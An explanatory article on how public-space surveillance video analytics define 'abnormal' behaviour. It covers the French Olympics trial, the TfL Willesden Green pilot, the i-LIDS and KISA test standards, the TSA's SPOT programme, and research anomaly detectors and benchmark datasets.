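# How public surveillance AI defines abnormal behaviour, and how the definition changes in use

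## What these systems do and what "abnormal" can mean

Behaviour-detecting surveillance software analyses live camera footage from streets, stations and other public places, and alerts staff when an event on a set list appears to be happening. Suppliers usually sell it as video analytics, while French officials call it "algorithmic processing" or "augmented" cameras. *What are "augmented" cameras and what are they used for?*, a guide from the French data protection authority (CNIL), lists the eight events that French law allowed such software to detect around the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games: abandoned objects, weapons, movement against the flow of traffic, entry into a prohibited or sensitive area, a person on the ground after a fall, crowd movements, excessive crowd density and the start of a fire.

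The usual argument for the software is that nobody can watch all the screens. The French national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras, 50,000 of them on trains, but only a few dozen video operators, according to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation of the Games trial.

Facial recognition may run on the same cameras as behaviour detection, but it identifies people rather than assessing what they seem to be doing. In live facial recognition, police software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) puts behaviour detection in a separate class of "inferential" technologies, which analyse the body and its movements to infer emotions or actions. Its example is software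 on CCTV at a known suicide hotspot that alerts a police station when someone repeatedly paces the area. The French law excluded biometric identification. Even so, an operator who receives a behaviour alert can follow that person from camera to camera by eye, as with any CCTV.

### From camera to response

During the French trial, a person walked into a railway tunnel closed to the public. A camera there was sending video to a server that ran the detection software. The supplier had trained the software on short clips, each labelled to show whether the event in question occurred, and it did not keep learning after installation.

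A detector of this general kind lists possible objects in each frame, such as "person", and scores each on how well the pixels match what it learned in training. The software drops objects that score below a threshold, then checks the rest against the condition the staff have set. For an intrusion, the condition is that a person is inside a zone the staff have drawn on the picture. When the condition is met, the server stamps the video stream with the time and type of event, which triggers an alert, a single notification on an operator's screen. In the French systems, the alert did not show which part of the picture had triggered it, so the operator had to find the cause.

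In the tunnel case, the operator saw the intruder on the live video and called a railway security team. The resulting offence report names the operator but not the software. It was the only such report from SNCF's part of the trial.

A missing alert can mean that nothing happened or that the equipment failed. Transport for London (TfL) tested a system at Willesden Green Underground station from October 2022 to September 2023. TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review* describes a fault in which about 4 million frames reached the processor in ten minutes instead of the expected 330,000. Processing fell to zero frames per second until the system recovered.

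Some detectors, which come from the research field of video anomaly detection, have no list of events. *A Survey of Single-Scene Video Anomaly Detection* (Ramachandra, Jones and Vatsavai, 2020) describes the standard procedure. A model learns from footage of one scene in which nothing abnormal happens. It then gives new footage from that scene an anomaly score, which is higher where the activity is less like the training footage. A threshold again turns scores into detections.

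### From watching screens to language models

The Metropolitan Police put up temporary cameras in Trafalgar Square in the 1960s, and for decades afterwards detection depended on whoever was watching the monitor. From about 2000, suppliers offered rule-based analytics. The software separated moving shapes from a fixed background and raised an alert when a shape crossed a line drawn on the picture or stayed in place for longer than a set time.

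Learned detectors became more common from about 2010. Early ones applied statistics to hand-designed measurements of motion and appearance. *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (Noghre, Pazho and Tabkhi, 2025) traces the later move to deep networks, which derive their own measurements from the data. The newest systems use vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, so a developer can describe the unwanted event in a sentence.

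Research has moved quickly in that direction. *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?* (Mumcu, Jones and colleagues, 2026) counted 46 papers on video anomaly detection at five large conferences in 2024 and 2025. Sixteen relied on a language model's built-in notion of normality instead of learning it solely from footage. Twenty used weak supervision, in which training labels apply to whole videos and don't mark when or where an event occurs. All 46 presented methods intended mainly for use across many scenes, and none modelled what is normal at each spot in one camera's view.

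Installed systems are more conservative and combine techniques from different generations. A typical loitering alert today combines a learned person detector with a kind of timer already familiar in 2000. The Comité d'évaluation expected vision-language models to perform very well and to be hard to regulate.

### Rare, forbidden, dangerous

"Abnormal" has at least three meanings in this field, and a system built for one of them will get the others wrong.

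In research, "abnormal" usually means rare. Ramachandra and colleagues define an anomaly as an unusual appearance or motion, or a usual one in an unusual place or at an unusual time. Rarity is a matter of degree. In their example, a tall man in a red shirt walking at one metre per second should get a low anomaly score, even if the training footage contains nobody quite like him. A man three metres tall, or one moving at ten metres per second, should get a much higher score. "Abnormal" can also mean against a rule, such as a traffic law, a railway by-law or a sign on a gate. It can also mean dangerous, either to other people or to the person on camera.

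Behaviour can be rare without breaking a rule, and the field's test datasets label some of it abnormal. The UCSD pedestrian datasets, which researchers have used for years to test detectors on footage of walkways, count wheelchairs as anomalies along with bicycles, skateboards and carts. Wheelchairs are uncommon in that footage, but using one on a footpath is allowed. The Subway dataset likewise puts a janitor cleaning the walls in the same category as people jumping the turnstiles. Fare evasion, by contrast, is forbidden but common. The Willesden Green system logged more than 300 alerts for it on some days.

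People can break a rule without endangering anyone. *CueBench* (2025), a benchmark that sorts events by how much they depend on context, lists queue-jumping with brawls and theft among its "absolute" anomalies. It treats smoking and motorcycling as conditional anomalies, which are abnormal only in some settings.

The difference between dangerous and rare behaviour matters most for safety work. Mishara, Bardon and Dupont (2016), in *Can CCTV identify people in public transit stations who are at risk*, had students watch five-minute recordings from the Montreal metro, 63 showing a person who was about to attempt suicide and 56 from the same cameras on other days. The students marked which of thirteen behaviours they saw, such as pacing to and from the platform edge or leaving an object behind. They noted none of the thirteen in 30 of the 63 recordings of people at risk. The students had clips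 from only one camera, while trained observers with footage from every camera in the station found easily observable signs in 50 of 60 cases. But the most common signs included standing or walking on the yellow safety line and looking down the tunnel for the train, which other passengers also do.

Developers often combine the three meanings in one label. *Street Scene* (2019), a dataset filmed above a single two-lane road, defines normal activity by written conditions that make anomalies of both jaywalking and walking one way along the pavement and then turning back. One of the prompts tested in *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score* (2026) asks for a single yes or no on whether the footage shows an "anomalous, suspicious, violent, criminal, or dangerous event", so the operator can't tell from a yes which word applied. Prompts also differ in how they treat doubtful cases. The prompt in *TAU-Bench*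 (2026) directs the model towards "Abnormal" when it is uncertain but some evidence of danger, rule violation or conflict is visible, while *QVAD* (2026), in its instructions for one dataset, classifies ambiguous activity as normal.

Context complicates all three meanings. Mumcu and colleagues give the example of a fight inside a boxing ring and another among the audience. The action is the same, but the second fight is a reason to send somebody because of where it happens.

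### Twelve minutes on a bench

A person who has been sitting on a platform bench for twelve minutes may be waiting for a friend, ill, homeless and in need of somewhere to sit, or thinking of suicide. These four situations can look identical on CCTV.

How rare the wait is depends on the timetable. When trains come every three minutes, a person who waits that long has let several go, but late on a Sunday everyone may wait that long. The wait probably breaks no rule. It may be dangerous in two of the four cases, and the right response differs in each: first aid, a conversation, an offer of shelter, or leaving the person alone.

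Software can readily measure time. TfL's system raised an alert when anyone had been on a bench for more than ten minutes. This was one of its safeguarding alerts, and TfL based some of the time limits for these alerts on past suicide attempts on its network. So our passenger triggers an alert, which is the same for all four people.

In the Montreal recordings, 31 of 60 attempts came within ten minutes of the person entering the station, too soon for a ten-minute bench rule to take effect. About two in five of the people who made an attempt let at least one train pass first, which nobody else on the platform did in the recordings. Mishara and colleagues add that ordinary passengers do sometimes let trains pass, and that nobody knows how often. There is little evidence on which to base any such time limit. *The Use of Closed-Circuit Television and Video in Suicide Prevention*, a 2021 review,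 found only three studies of behaviour before an attempt, two of them in metro stations.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

Suppose that software checks 1,000 one-minute clips for unattended objects, and that 20 of the clips contain one. The counts below are invented.

| | Unattended object | No unattended object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 true positives | 24 false positives | 40 |
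| No alert | 4 false negatives | 956 true negatives | 960 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 16 of 40, or 40%. Recall is the share of real events that raise an alert, 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of uneventful clips that raise an alert, 24 of 980, or about 2.4%. The base rate is the share of all clips that contain an event, 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Even with a false-positive rate of 2.4%, most of the alerts are wrong, because uneventful clips outnumber clips with an event by 49 to 1.

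Changing the threshold changes all of these numbers except the base rate. With a stricter setting, the same software might find 10 of the objects and raise only 5 false alerts, for a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Research papers most often report the area under this curve, the AUC. When the software scores frames, the AUC is the chance that a random abnormal frame scores above a random normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The AUC covers every threshold, but a control room has to choose one. Noghre and colleagues object that the field's usual metrics leave out both this choice and the consequences of false alarms.

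The word "correct" is ambiguous. The Comité d'évaluation distinguishes technical false positives, where the event did not meet the system's definition, from operational false positives, where the event met the definition but the alert was of no use to the operator. An alert for a maintenance worker with permission to be on the tracks is an operational false positive. An alert for a suitcase whose owner is standing just outside the picture arguably is too. Supervisors at Willesden Green could make the same distinction with three buttons, labelled "Invalid", "Valid (No Action Required)" and "Valid (Action Required)".

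If 6 of the 16 true positives in the table were cleaners' buckets, which SNCF classed as not relevant, precision would still be 40% by the system's definition but 25% if only useful alerts counted as correct. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

Recall is harder to measure in the field. The system sends no alert when it misses an event, so someone has to watch the footage independently and compare the events they see with the alerts, which the organisations in the French trial rarely did.

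### The specification and how it moves

A system's specification is the full set of rules, data, prompts and settings that define what it is meant to flag. In the bench example, it includes the clips used to train the person detector, the outline of the bench on the camera image and the ten-minute limit. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what the operator cares about. Ten minutes of sitting is a proxy for distress. TfL wanted to detect aggression but could not, partly because of the training data it would have needed, so it used raised arms as a proxy.

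Dataset shift is a difference between the footage a system was built on and the footage it processes in use. Technicians in France calibrated the software in fine weather before the Olympics. When heavy rain fell at the start of the Games, detection got worse, and operators had to switch off some cameras temporarily.

Objective drift is a change over time in what a deployed system is used to detect in practice, whether or not the model changes. TfL introduced its "person on floor" alert to detect people who were injured or unwell, but at station entrances it also detected rough sleepers and beggars, whom staff then monitored remotely. Function creep is the extension of a system beyond its approved purposes. The Willesden Green trial began with the principle that the system would blur all faces, but TfL obtained approval to unblur fare evaders' faces for the second six months.

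## Writing abnormality as rules

A rule like the ten-minute bench alert has four parts, and changing any of them changes who gets flagged. The parts are a type of object (a person), a zone drawn on the camera picture (the bench), a quantity the software measures (usually a duration, here time in the zone), and a threshold for that quantity (ten minutes).

*Video Event Recognition for Surveillance Applications (VERSA)* (2010) contains a loitering rule in a few lines of Prolog, a programming language for logic. The program collects every frame in which a person overlaps the chosen area, joins those frames into intervals, closes small gaps and reports any interval longer than a limit. The user sets the limit, which a comment in the code explains as the time "considered 'too long'". At 25 frames per second, ten minutes is 15,000 frames, so the same rule for the bench looks like this:

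> Raise an alert for p if there are frames s and e such that:
> p is a person, and
> p overlaps the bench zone in every frame from s to e, and
> e − s > 15,000.

Our passenger, who has been there for twelve minutes, meets the condition. But p is a number that tracking software gives to a moving shape. If a crowd hides the passenger for longer than the permitted gap, the count restarts, and a twelve-minute wait can become two six-minute waits, neither long enough to trigger an alert. If the permitted gap is long, someone who walks to the vending machine and comes back is still counted as waiting continuously. If the tracker gives the same number to two people who use the bench in turn, together they can trigger an alert that neither would have triggered alone. The length of the gap is as much a part of the specification as the ten minutes, but the public is unlikely to hear of it.

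Intrusion rules depend less on time. *Key technologies and application for radar and smart video fusion* (2023) defines an intrusion as an object of an unauthorised class moving in a protected area during a prohibited time. "Class" here means something like person or vehicle, since a camera can't show who has permission.

Developers agree less about loitering. *I-SAFE* (2019) defines it as moving back and forth around a central spot. That definition excludes our passenger, who hasn't moved, but includes someone who paces the platform edge for two minutes, whom a ten-minute rule would miss.

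### On the platform or on the track

A zone is drawn on a flat picture but is meant to protect an area of ground. Suppose a camera hangs 3 metres above a platform. A passenger 1.75 metres tall stands 6 metres away, and the track begins 2 metres behind the passenger. If we treat platform and track as level, a straight line from the lens over the top of the passenger's head reaches the ground 14.4 metres from the camera (6 × 3 ÷ 1.25). In the picture, the passenger's body from about mid-thigh up covers the track. A rule triggered by any overlap between a person and the track zone will report this passenger as an intruder, even though they are standing safely on the platform.

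The usual remedy is to test only the lowest point of the box that the detector draws around the person, where the feet should be. This works while the feet are visible. If luggage hides the passenger below the waist, 1 metre from the ground, the lowest visible point lines up with ground 9 metres from the camera (6 × 3 ÷ 2), and the software places the passenger a metre onto the track. Staff can stop these alerts by moving the edge of the zone away from the platform, but then someone who has just climbed down is outside the zone. The Comité d'évaluation listed the difficulty of drawing a useful detection zone among the factors that affected performance in the French trial.

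### Eight events in a decree

France tried to define in law what the software could look for. The 2023 Olympics law allowed the software to detect "predetermined events" that might present or reveal a risk of terrorism or of serious harm to people, and a decree of 28 August 2023 named eight. The left-hand column below follows the translation in *Algorithmic detection of 'abnormal events' during the Paris Olympic and Paralympic Games* (Bouadi and Lelieur, 2024). The other columns give a plausible proxy for each event and some remaining questions.

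| Event in the decree | Something software can measure | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned objects | An object that stays still with nobody near it | How long, how near, and whether the owner may be out of the picture |
| Presence or use of a weapon | A shape like a gun or knife | Toys, kitchen knives in their packaging, police pistols |
| Person or vehicle not following the common direction of traffic | A path that runs against an arrow on the picture | How many steps the wrong way count |
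| Person or vehicle in a prohibited or sensitive area | Feet or wheels inside a zone | Who has permission, and what makes an area "sensitive" |
| Person on the ground following a fall | A body lying flat | Whether the software has to see the fall |
| Crowd movement | Many people changing speed or direction at once | How many people, and whether a rush for a train counts |
| Excessive density of people | People per square metre | The number, and whether it is the same for a platform and a concert |
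| Start of a fire | Flames or smoke | Flares, barbecues, steam |

Even the wording can be read in more than one way. Bouadi and Lelieur write of the "common" direction of traffic, but Laanstra-Corn and Sewell (2024), in *Algorithmic Surveillance Takes the Stage at the Paris Olympics*, write of the "designated" direction. Walking against the common direction is rare behaviour, but it breaks a rule only if that direction is also designated. A station corridor with no signs has no designated direction, so walking against the flow there can only be rare behaviour. Laanstra-Corn and Sewell also translate the crowd event as "unusual" crowd movement, and detecting that would need some record of usual movement.

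In *Amendement n° 271*, the members of parliament Breton and Seitlinger proposed that a decree define the "precise characteristics" of the events. Parliament rejected the amendment. Another amendment in the Assemblée nationale noted that "predetermined events" could cover many distinct situations, and asked for the criteria used to characterise them. The decree that followed names the events but gives no durations, distances or densities, so suppliers and operators had to decide much of the definition when they set up the cameras.

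The law's defenders sometimes spoke as if it covered much more. Laanstra-Corn and Sewell quote Sacha Houlié, who chaired the National Assembly's law commission, arguing that algorithmic processing would have recognised "the abnormal behavior" and prevented the 2016 lorry attack in Nice. None of the eight events is abnormal behaviour as such. The closest to the Nice attack is a vehicle in a prohibited area, but a lorry driving onto a promenade would meet that definition only once the attack had begun, unless the driver had gone there earlier. An alert might still have saved lives if somebody could have stopped the lorry quickly enough.

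### Sixty seconds

Official test suites can't leave these details open, because somebody has to decide whether each alert was right. The best documented is i-LIDS, a library of CCTV footage that the British government used from 2006 to test detection software. The Home Office's *i-LIDS User Guide* (2011) has an exact answer to the question of the owner who stands outside the picture. An object is abandoned when four things are true:

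- a person put it on the floor or a seat in the detection area, having had it with them when they came into view;
- that person has left the detection area without it;
- more than sixty seconds later they have not returned to it;
- the object is still there.

Under this rule, a bag counts as abandoned after a minute even if its owner is one step outside the zone and watching it the whole time, or if the owner's sister is sitting beside it. A bag that was already on the platform when the footage began doesn't count as abandoned, because the footage doesn't show who put it down.

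The library had three other main scenarios for detecting events, along with thermal and infrared footage and a test of following people between cameras. The last two columns give the weighting, α, used in the scoring formula.

| Scenario | Condition for an alert | α, live alerts | α, recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned baggage | The four conditions above | 0.35 | 35 |
| Parked vehicle | A vehicle stops in a no-parking zone and stays still for over sixty seconds | 0.55 | 60 |
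| Doorway | A door opens and somebody goes in or out | 0.5 | 24 |
| Sterile zone | A person is present between two security fences | 0.65 | 75 |

The guide describes the vehicle scenario as being about "suspiciously parked vehicles", but the condition does not require anything suspicious, and the vehicle types in the index include ambulances. The sterile-zone event is called "Fence Attack", but a person only has to be in the zone to trigger it. The index of abandoned objects includes newspapers and drinks cans as well as rucksacks, so the software ought to report an event when a commuter leaves a newspaper on a platform seat and catches a train. These definitions are easy to test, which is presumably why the Home Office chose them, but they do not closely match the concerns behind them.

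The Home Office made three sets of footage for each scenario and had actors stage many of the events. In the standard scenarios, each set was about 24 hours long. Manufacturers could use two of the sets for development and testing. The Home Office kept the third private and used it to test the systems that manufacturers submitted. A system had to raise an alert within ten seconds of an event meeting the definition. A later alert counted as a false positive.

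The score combined recall r and precision p, both by the test's own definition:

> F1 = (α + 1)rp ÷ (r + αp)

The score is close to precision when α is small and close to recall when α is large. The F1 score in most research papers uses an α of 1. The Home Office used low values of α for software that interrupts an operator and high values for software that only starts a recording, where false alerts do less harm.

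The invented detector from the table of 1,000 clips has a recall of 80% and a precision of 40%. With the baggage weightings, it scores 0.46 for live alerts and 0.78 for recording. The stricter threshold lowers its recall to 50% and raises its precision to 67%, which improves its live-alert score to 0.61 but reduces its recording score to 0.50. Manufacturers needed a score of 0.7 on the public test footage to enter the official trials. The Home Office told them that the real pass marks were considerably higher, but kept the figures secret.

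i-LIDS measured how closely detectors matched its definition, which called for an alert after sixty seconds. A detector that reported a bag after thirty seconds would have earned a false positive for alerting too early. One that waited ninety seconds would have earned a false positive and a miss. Either delay might suit a particular station better than sixty seconds, but the score didn't measure that.

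A rule can also score poorly because of how the videos were labelled. *A Probabilistic Logic Programming Event Calculus* (2012) applied written rules to 28 surveillance videos that other researchers had labelled by hand, and the rule for leaving an object had low precision. In one video, somebody leaves an object at frame 946 and it disappears at frame 1354. That video produced 358 false positives that more consistent labelling would have avoided. In another, a person puts a bag next to a chair, walks out of the scene, returns a couple of seconds later and picks it up. Whether this counts as leaving the bag depends on why the question is being asked, and under the i-LIDS definition it does not.

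The Home Office stopped distributing the footage on 30 November 2014, and its website now marks the guide as withdrawn. The definitions are still in use in the IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026), an international standard for testing video analytics, whose annexes contain i-LIDS scenarios such as parked vehicles and the sterile zone. The standard separates "core" capabilities, such as detecting that an object has stopped or which way it is moving, from "complex" ones that combine them. Complex capabilities include detecting loitering, abandoned objects and a "potential terrorist attack using a vehicle", a name that adds a motive to a combination of movements.

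### Certified loitering

The 2026 standard also has a section on loitering, intrusion and abandonment, contributed by South Korea. The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) runs a certification test for "intelligent CCTV", as it is called in Korea. About 140 companies had passed by October 2023, according to *AI 기반 지능형 CCTV 이상행위 탐지 성능 개선 방안* (2023), a Korean paper on improving the detection of abnormal behaviour. The general part of the test covers ten fields, including loitering, intrusion, abandonment, fighting, arson and collapse. The safety part covers six more, including suicide and infectious disease. KISA's clips last up to ten minutes. They include footage from near, middle and far cameras, at six times of day, and in snow, rain and fog.

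An alert counts as correct if it comes between two seconds before the event and ten seconds after it, as Kim reported in *U+ Intelligent CCTV Receives KISA Certification in Intrusion, Loitering, and Arson Detection*. The pass mark is 90% accuracy, according to Asia Economy's *ADT Caps Obtains Certification for Intelligent CCTV Performance Testing*.

A twelve-second window suits an intruder climbing a fence, who crosses it at a definite moment. Loitering has no such moment, so whoever labels the footage has to choose one, and a supplier whose software starts counting from a different point can fail by a few seconds. The Korean paper similarly argues that an intrusion into a particular building is fairly easy to define, but that walking around or often turning up in the same place isn't enough to count as loitering. It calls for clearer example footage so that software doesn't simply flag repeated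 movement.

Smart City Korea's *AI-based Selective Monitoring System* (2023), a government brochure, defines six of these behaviours in one line each. Wandering is when "1~3 people wander around a specific space". A fight involves two, three or six people. These numbers may be the group sizes in the sample footage, since the brochure lists a filming location beside each behaviour. If so, the definitions describe the filmed examples, and fights between four people are left out only because none were filmed.

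In the brochure, abandoned objects include dumped rubbish as well as bags. Software can detect both in much the same way, by finding an object that stays after the person who brought it has gone. French law treats them differently. According to CNIL's *Caméras augmentées sur la voie publique* (2024), a local authority may not, for example, use its street cameras to detect fly-tipping automatically unless a law allows it. The Olympics law allowed automatic detection of abandoned objects as possible signs of terrorism or serious danger, so whether detecting a black sack on the pavement is lawful depends on why the authority is looking for it.

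### Asking the people who watch

Developers can ask security staff what counts as abnormal instead of inventing a definition themselves. SUBITO, an EU project on unattended baggage, did this. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* describes how the project based its requirements on security users' view of unattended bags and the logic they used to decide what should raise an alarm. The project also set out to find the bag's owner quickly, which is sensible because an operator who can see the owner nearby doesn't need to clear the platform.

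Two other EU projects that began in 2009 were much broader in scope. ADABTS, led by the Swedish Defence Research Agency, planned to build models of abnormal and threatening behaviour from experts' classifications and from studies of CCTV operators at work. INDECT, led by a university in Kraków with police forces among its partners, looked for threats in both video and online material. Studying operators can show what they pay attention to, but not whether the people they notice are more dangerous than the people they ignore, since operators seldom learn much about anyone they didn't stop.

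The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tried a list of suspicious behaviours on a very large scale, using airport officers instead of software. In its Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) programme, officers watched for behaviours and appearances that the TSA took as signs of stress, fear or deception. Each was worth a number of points. Officers sent passengers whose total passed one threshold to extra screening, and called in a police officer for a higher total. This scoring system is a rule in the same sense as the bench alert.

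The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed SPOT several times. Its 2010 report covered just over four years, during which about 2 billion passengers boarded at airports with the programme. Officers sent about 152,000 of them to extra screening and referred about 14,000 to the police, who made roughly 1,100 arrests. This was fewer than one arrest for every hundred people sent to extra screening. The largest group of those arrested were people in the country illegally, whom the TSA had not designed the list to find.

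In 2013 the GAO recommended that the TSA limit the programme's funding. It cited reviews of more than 400 studies, which found that people judge deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better. By 2017 the TSA had revised its list. The GAO checked the 36 new indicators that year and found no valid evidence for 28 of them.

The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the TSA, rejected the 2013 recommendation. Its main evidence was a 2011 study it had commissioned, in which SPOT was about nine times as likely as random selection to find a "high-risk" traveller. But the GAO found weaknesses in the study's design and data. "High-risk" included people with false documents or prohibited items, so even a sound result would not have shown whether the list could pick out a terrorist. The department also argued that much of the research on lie detection had little to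 do with airport screening. This is a fair point, because a student lying in a laboratory has less to lose than a smuggler in a queue.

SPOT casts doubt on some rules and has little bearing on others. A person on the track is in danger whatever they intend, so an intrusion rule doesn't need to predict anything. A loitering rule meant to find thieves does make a prediction, so it needs evidence that people who stay longer are more likely to steal. The bench rule falls between these two. A long wait isn't harmful, but the response can be a kind word, which burdens the passenger much less than a search.

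### Arguing with a rule

The great advantage of a written rule is that people can disagree with it without seeing the code or knowing how the software works. A homelessness charity can read "ten minutes on a bench" and ask why the limit isn't twenty, and a passenger can check the time with a watch. Either can also notice that a rule for abandoned baggage counts a newspaper as baggage.

Rules also make it easier to tell technical false positives from operational ones. If a rule defines a bag as abandoned after sixty seconds, an alert at twenty seconds is a technical false positive, because the software has misapplied the rule. An alert at sixty-one seconds, while the owner is buying coffee just outside the zone, is operational, because the software has applied the rule correctly but the definition includes harmless behaviour. An auditor can distinguish the two using only the footage, the zone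 and the time limit.

That works only if the operator publishes the settings, since a list of names like the one in the French decree gives an auditor little to work with. It also covers only part of the system, because the learned detector that decides whether a shape is a person is not as easy to read as the line of code that compares a duration with 15,000 frames. And a rule applies only to situations that somebody anticipated. For example, a man climbing onto the station roof meets none of the eight French definitions unless somebody has already drawn a zone there.

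## Learning what is normal from ordinary footage

A detector trained on footage of ordinary days might catch the man on the station roof without anybody drawing a zone there, because nobody in that footage is on the roof. Researchers call this a one-class detector because its training footage contains only one class of activity, the normal. Developers don't have to film fights or think of every threat in advance, but they still have to decide which footage counts as ordinary. That choice determines much of what a written rule would otherwise specify.

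The review *Advancing Video Anomaly Detection* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) groups the main methods by whether the software reconstructs new footage, predicts it, or measures its distance from examples of normal activity.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it. Hasan, Choi and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Temporal Regularity in Video Sequences*, built one that takes 204 numbers describing shape and motion in a small piece of video, passes them through a layer of only 30 neurons, and tries to output the original 204. They also built a version that works directly on the frames. Because the narrow layer can't carry everything, training favours whatever helps to restore ordinary footage. If x is the input and f(x) is the network's copy of it, the reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences:

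> e = ‖x − f(x)‖²

Pedestrians walking past should give a small error, and somebody throwing a backpack into the air should give a larger one. To get a score between 0 and 1, researchers rescale the errors within each video:

> anomaly score = (e − lowest e) ÷ (highest e − lowest e)

Papers often report one minus this number and call it a regularity score.

Hasan and colleagues assume that everything in the training videos is regular. If those videos include a theft that nobody noticed, the network learns from it too. A deeper problem is that training makes the error small on normal footage but doesn't make it large on anything else. A powerful network may learn to copy images in general, including images of bicycles and fights.

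### Future-frame prediction

Because of that difficulty, *Future Frame Prediction for Anomaly Detection* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2017) uses prediction instead. Its network takes four frames and predicts the fifth. Training penalises errors in brightness, edges and motion. Someone walking across the picture is fairly easy to predict, but when a bicycle enters a walkway or two men start fighting, the predicted frame comes out blurred and discoloured.

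The researchers compare the predicted frame with the real one using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of image quality:

> PSNR = 10 log₁₀(M² ÷ mean squared error)

M is the highest pixel value in the predicted frame. If M is 1, a mean squared error of 0.001 gives a PSNR of 30, and an error of 0.01 gives 20. A high PSNR means a good prediction, so the anomaly score turns the scale round:

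> anomaly score = 1 − (PSNR − lowest PSNR) ÷ (highest PSNR − lowest PSNR)

On Ped2, one of the UCSD walkway datasets, this method reached an AUC of 0.954, against 0.850 for the autoencoder that Hasan and colleagues trained on frames. On ShanghaiTech, which has 13 scenes, it reached 0.728, against 0.609. The approach is still in use. *Forward Consistency Learning with Gated Context Aggregation for Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) adds the error for the next frame to the error for a later one, then computes a PSNR and rescales it in the same way.

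The rescaling causes problems outside a laboratory. Suppose people walk past in one clip and its PSNR varies only between 34 and 36. The frame at 34 still gets an anomaly score of 1, the same as the lowest frame, at 20, in a clip with a fight. This does little harm on Ped2, which has 12 abnormal events in its 12 test clips according to ShanghaiTech University's dataset comparison page, *ShanghaiTech Campus dataset (Anomaly Detection)*, but a station camera may record nothing of interest for days. The formula also needs the highest and lowest values for the whole video, which a live system can't have until the video ends, so a supplier would have to set the scale some other way.

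### Distance from the nearest example

Another option is to keep examples of normal activity and look up the closest one. *Street Scene*, which introduced the road dataset, also introduced a detector of this kind. It cuts the video into overlapping patches, each 40 pixels square and a few frames long, and describes each patch by how its pixels move between frames. The anomaly score is the distance from a new patch, u, to the nearest stored example, v, from the same part of the picture:

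> distance = the sum over i of |uᵢ − vᵢ| ÷ (|uᵢ| + |vᵢ| + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. As it collects examples, the software discards any patch too similar to one it already has. It typically keeps 1,000 to 3,000 examples for each busy part of the street and a single example for a stretch of wall.

Many detectors compare descriptions from a neural network instead of raw motion. Each description is a long list of numbers, and the cosine similarity between two lists is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. One simple score uses the five most similar normal examples, n₁ to n₅:

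> anomaly score = 1 − (cos(x, n₁) + … + cos(x, n₅)) ÷ 5

Suppose a platform camera records our passenger sitting upright on the bench, and later records somebody lying across it. The similarities below are invented.

| Clip | Five highest similarities | Mean | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting upright | 0.98, 0.97, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 | 0.966 | 0.034 |
| Lying across the bench | 0.80, 0.79, 0.78, 0.78, 0.75 | 0.780 | 0.22 |

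The second score is more than six times the first, which means only that the second clip is less like the stored footage, not that there is a 22% chance of any event.

If the normal footage also included one earlier clip of somebody lying down, with a similarity of 0.99, the 0.75 would drop out of the top five, the mean would rise to 0.828 and the score would fall to about 0.17. A detector that used only the nearest example would give a score of 0.01, so a single earlier occurrence would make lying on the bench normal. The same is true of the *Street Scene* method. Because it discards near-duplicates, an action that happened once in training and one that happened ten thousand times can each leave a single example. The method therefore tests whether something similar has happened before, which is not quite the same as testing whether it is rare.

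### What the benchmarks count as abnormal

Researchers usually compare these detectors on a small group of public datasets.

| Dataset | Scenes | Training frames | Abnormal events in test footage | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD Ped1 | 1 | 6,800 | 54 | Bicycles, skaters, carts, people walking across the path |
| UCSD Ped2 | 1 | 2,550 | 23 | As for Ped1 |
| CUHK Avenue | 1 | 15,328 | 47 | Running, loitering, throwing papers or a bag |
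| ShanghaiTech | 13 | Over 270,000 | 130 | Chasing, brawling |
| Street Scene | 1 | 56,847 | 205 | Jaywalking, cycling outside the bike lane, loitering |

The ShanghaiTech row comes from ShanghaiTech University and the others from *Street Scene*. The two sources give different event counts. *Street Scene* counts 23 in Ped2, nearly twice as many as the university does.

Few of these events would worry a control room operator. Most of the anomalies in Avenue are staged, and one is a child skipping across the walkway. Street Scene has no staged events, and none of its 17 anomaly types is assault or theft. Jaywalking, cycling outside the lane and loitering make up 139 of the 205 events. The rest include dogs on the pavement, a worker in the bushes, a parking attendant writing a ticket and two cases of a person sitting on a bench.

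Some of the events aren't rare either. Street Scene's test footage lasts about 2.7 hours and contains 61 cases of jaywalking, or one every two minutes and forty seconds on average. The researchers may have picked busy clips, but jaywalking isn't unusual on that road. It counts as abnormal because their written conditions for normal activity excluded it from the training footage. The bench sitters are anomalies for the same reason. The conditions allow people to walk, jog, push a pushchair, get in and out of cars or stop at a parking meter, but not to sit down. So a detector trained on this footage learns what is normal from an hour or so of video that people selected by rules, rather than from everything that usually happens on the street.

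*A Day on Campus* (Mantini, Li and Shah, 2020) took the opposite approach, using a single camera at a university. The dataset's website, *ADOC*, offers 24 continuous hours of footage and defines anomalies as statistically rare events. Its list of anomalies includes carrying an umbrella, as well as 238 people riding bicycles (about ten an hour), 132 people on the grass and 58 "having a conversation".

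### How a wheelchair became an anomaly

The UCSD label for wheelchair users follows from how the researchers divided their footage. They put a fixed camera above campus walkways and recorded whatever came past. The normal clips contain only people on foot. In the test clips, the researchers marked anything else on the walkway as abnormal, along with pedestrians who moved in unusual ways, such as cutting across the path. They therefore labelled the few people in wheelchairs as abnormal, as they did bicycles and carts.

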